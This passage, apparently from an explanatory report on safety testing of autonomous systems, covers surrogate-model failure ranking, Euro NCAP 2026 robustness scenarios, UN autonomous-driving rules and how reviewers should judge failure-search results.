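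The researchers also tested the surrogate outside its usual conditions. The next table shows how often it gave a failing test a higher score than a passing one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Test conditions | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| Parking, usual conditions | 82% |
| Parking, target slots missing from training | 63% |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 81% |
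| Humanoid, usual conditions | 80% |
| Humanoid, the 5% of starts with the most unusual torso height | 77% |
| Toy car, usual conditions | 83% |
| Toy car, the 20% of roads with the most curves | 75% |

The parking results suggest that the surrogate handled a continuous value outside its range much better than an item missing from a list. A starting position slightly beyond the range has close neighbours in the training data, whereas a new target slot may have no relevant ones. This is only one task, so other systems may behave differently. The humanoid and toy-car tests are milder because their unusual cases are selected from a random pool.

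The surrogate's scores only rank tests. The researchers trained the network on extra copies of failed episodes, so a score of 0.34 does not mean a 34% chance of failure, and averaging the scores would not give a failure rate. The 50 simulator runs catch false alarms but leave out the tests that scored low, so an evaluation with a surrogate also needs to run tests chosen at random, regardless of score.

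### Published evaluations that combine lists and ranges

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combined discrete scenarios with wider parameter ranges in its 2026 tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that some cars did well under exact test conditions but worse after small, realistic changes. The scenarios include a car braking ahead, a crossing pedestrian and a motorcycle in the path of a turning car. Each scenario has its own ranges for quantities such as speed and point of impact.

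The test in which the car ahead brakes used to have four cases. According to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), it now has a grid of eleven speeds, from 30 to 130 kilometres per hour, and seven points of impact. About 80% of the score depends on standard conditions and 10% on harder ones, such as higher speeds. The last 10% depends on added variations, such as a different following distance.

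For variations that test a car's decisions and control, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform. Euro NCAP then chooses one variation for each scenario at random and checks the prediction in randomly selected tests, so the manufacturer cannot choose the tests. The results do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the test grid does not reflect how often each situation occurs in real traffic. Using one variation at a time also misses failures that occur only when two are combined, and testing at speeds 10 kilometres per hour apart can miss a failure confined to a narrow range between them.

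*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The proposal described in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor vehicles after release. A manufacturer could replay simulated failures on the track and add failures from the road to its regression set.

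### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for a random search with the same budget as the guided search. In the invented example, 1,200 random pictures would contain about five failures from the orange group, with a 99.5% chance of at least one, so random search would almost certainly have found the same confirmed weakness. The guided search had the advantage of finding far more failures, enough to map the region.

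The budget should include any tests that the method needs before it starts. Sorokin and colleagues spent 7.4 hours collecting data to train their method, then divided that time across six three-hour searches. Counted this way, the method took 62 seconds per confirmed failure in the braking test. With only one search, it would have taken about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the realistic simulator alone, so the method saves time only for teams that reuse the training data.

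The company should also test the search on planted failures. It could make a copy of the detector that misses cars in 20 small regions, then give the copy to testers who don't know where the regions are. If they find 14, the search finds about 70% of failures of that size and kind, with a 95% range of roughly 46% to 88%. A guided search has no slope to follow when regions have abrupt edges, so the company should also plant gradual weaknesses, for example by leaving some kinds of picture out of a copy's training data, as Ruiz and colleagues did with turned heads.

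A search should be run more than once because its starting points and later choices are partly random. Sorokin and colleagues' search found between 32 and 150 failures per run in six runs of the braking test with the realistic simulator alone. The reviewer should see the result of every run and, if the simulator is unstable, how often each reported failure recurred.

The report should give separate counts of all failures, those that people accepted as valid, those that recurred on the real system, and distinct groups of failures. For the vehicle detector, the search and sweep found 183 failures in three groups, and one group passed both checks. Using 183 as the headline figure would make the detector look much worse than the evidence supports and the search look more productive than it was.

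Finally, the report should state which values and ranges nobody tested. Euro NCAP's protocol specifies a dry track, a temperature between 5 and 40 degrees, wind below 10 metres per second and visibility of more than a kilometre for its basic tests, so a reader can see what they leave out. The vehicle company's statement could read as follows:

- We tested five paint colours. We did not test silver or any other colour.
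- We tested distances from 5 to 100 metres and angles from 0 to 180 degrees, which show only one side of the car.
- We used one fog density and left out pictures that were almost black.
- We did not test overturned cars or cars partly hidden behind other objects.
- We tested 8 of the 60 combinations with at least 160 pictures each, and the other 52 with about 13 each.
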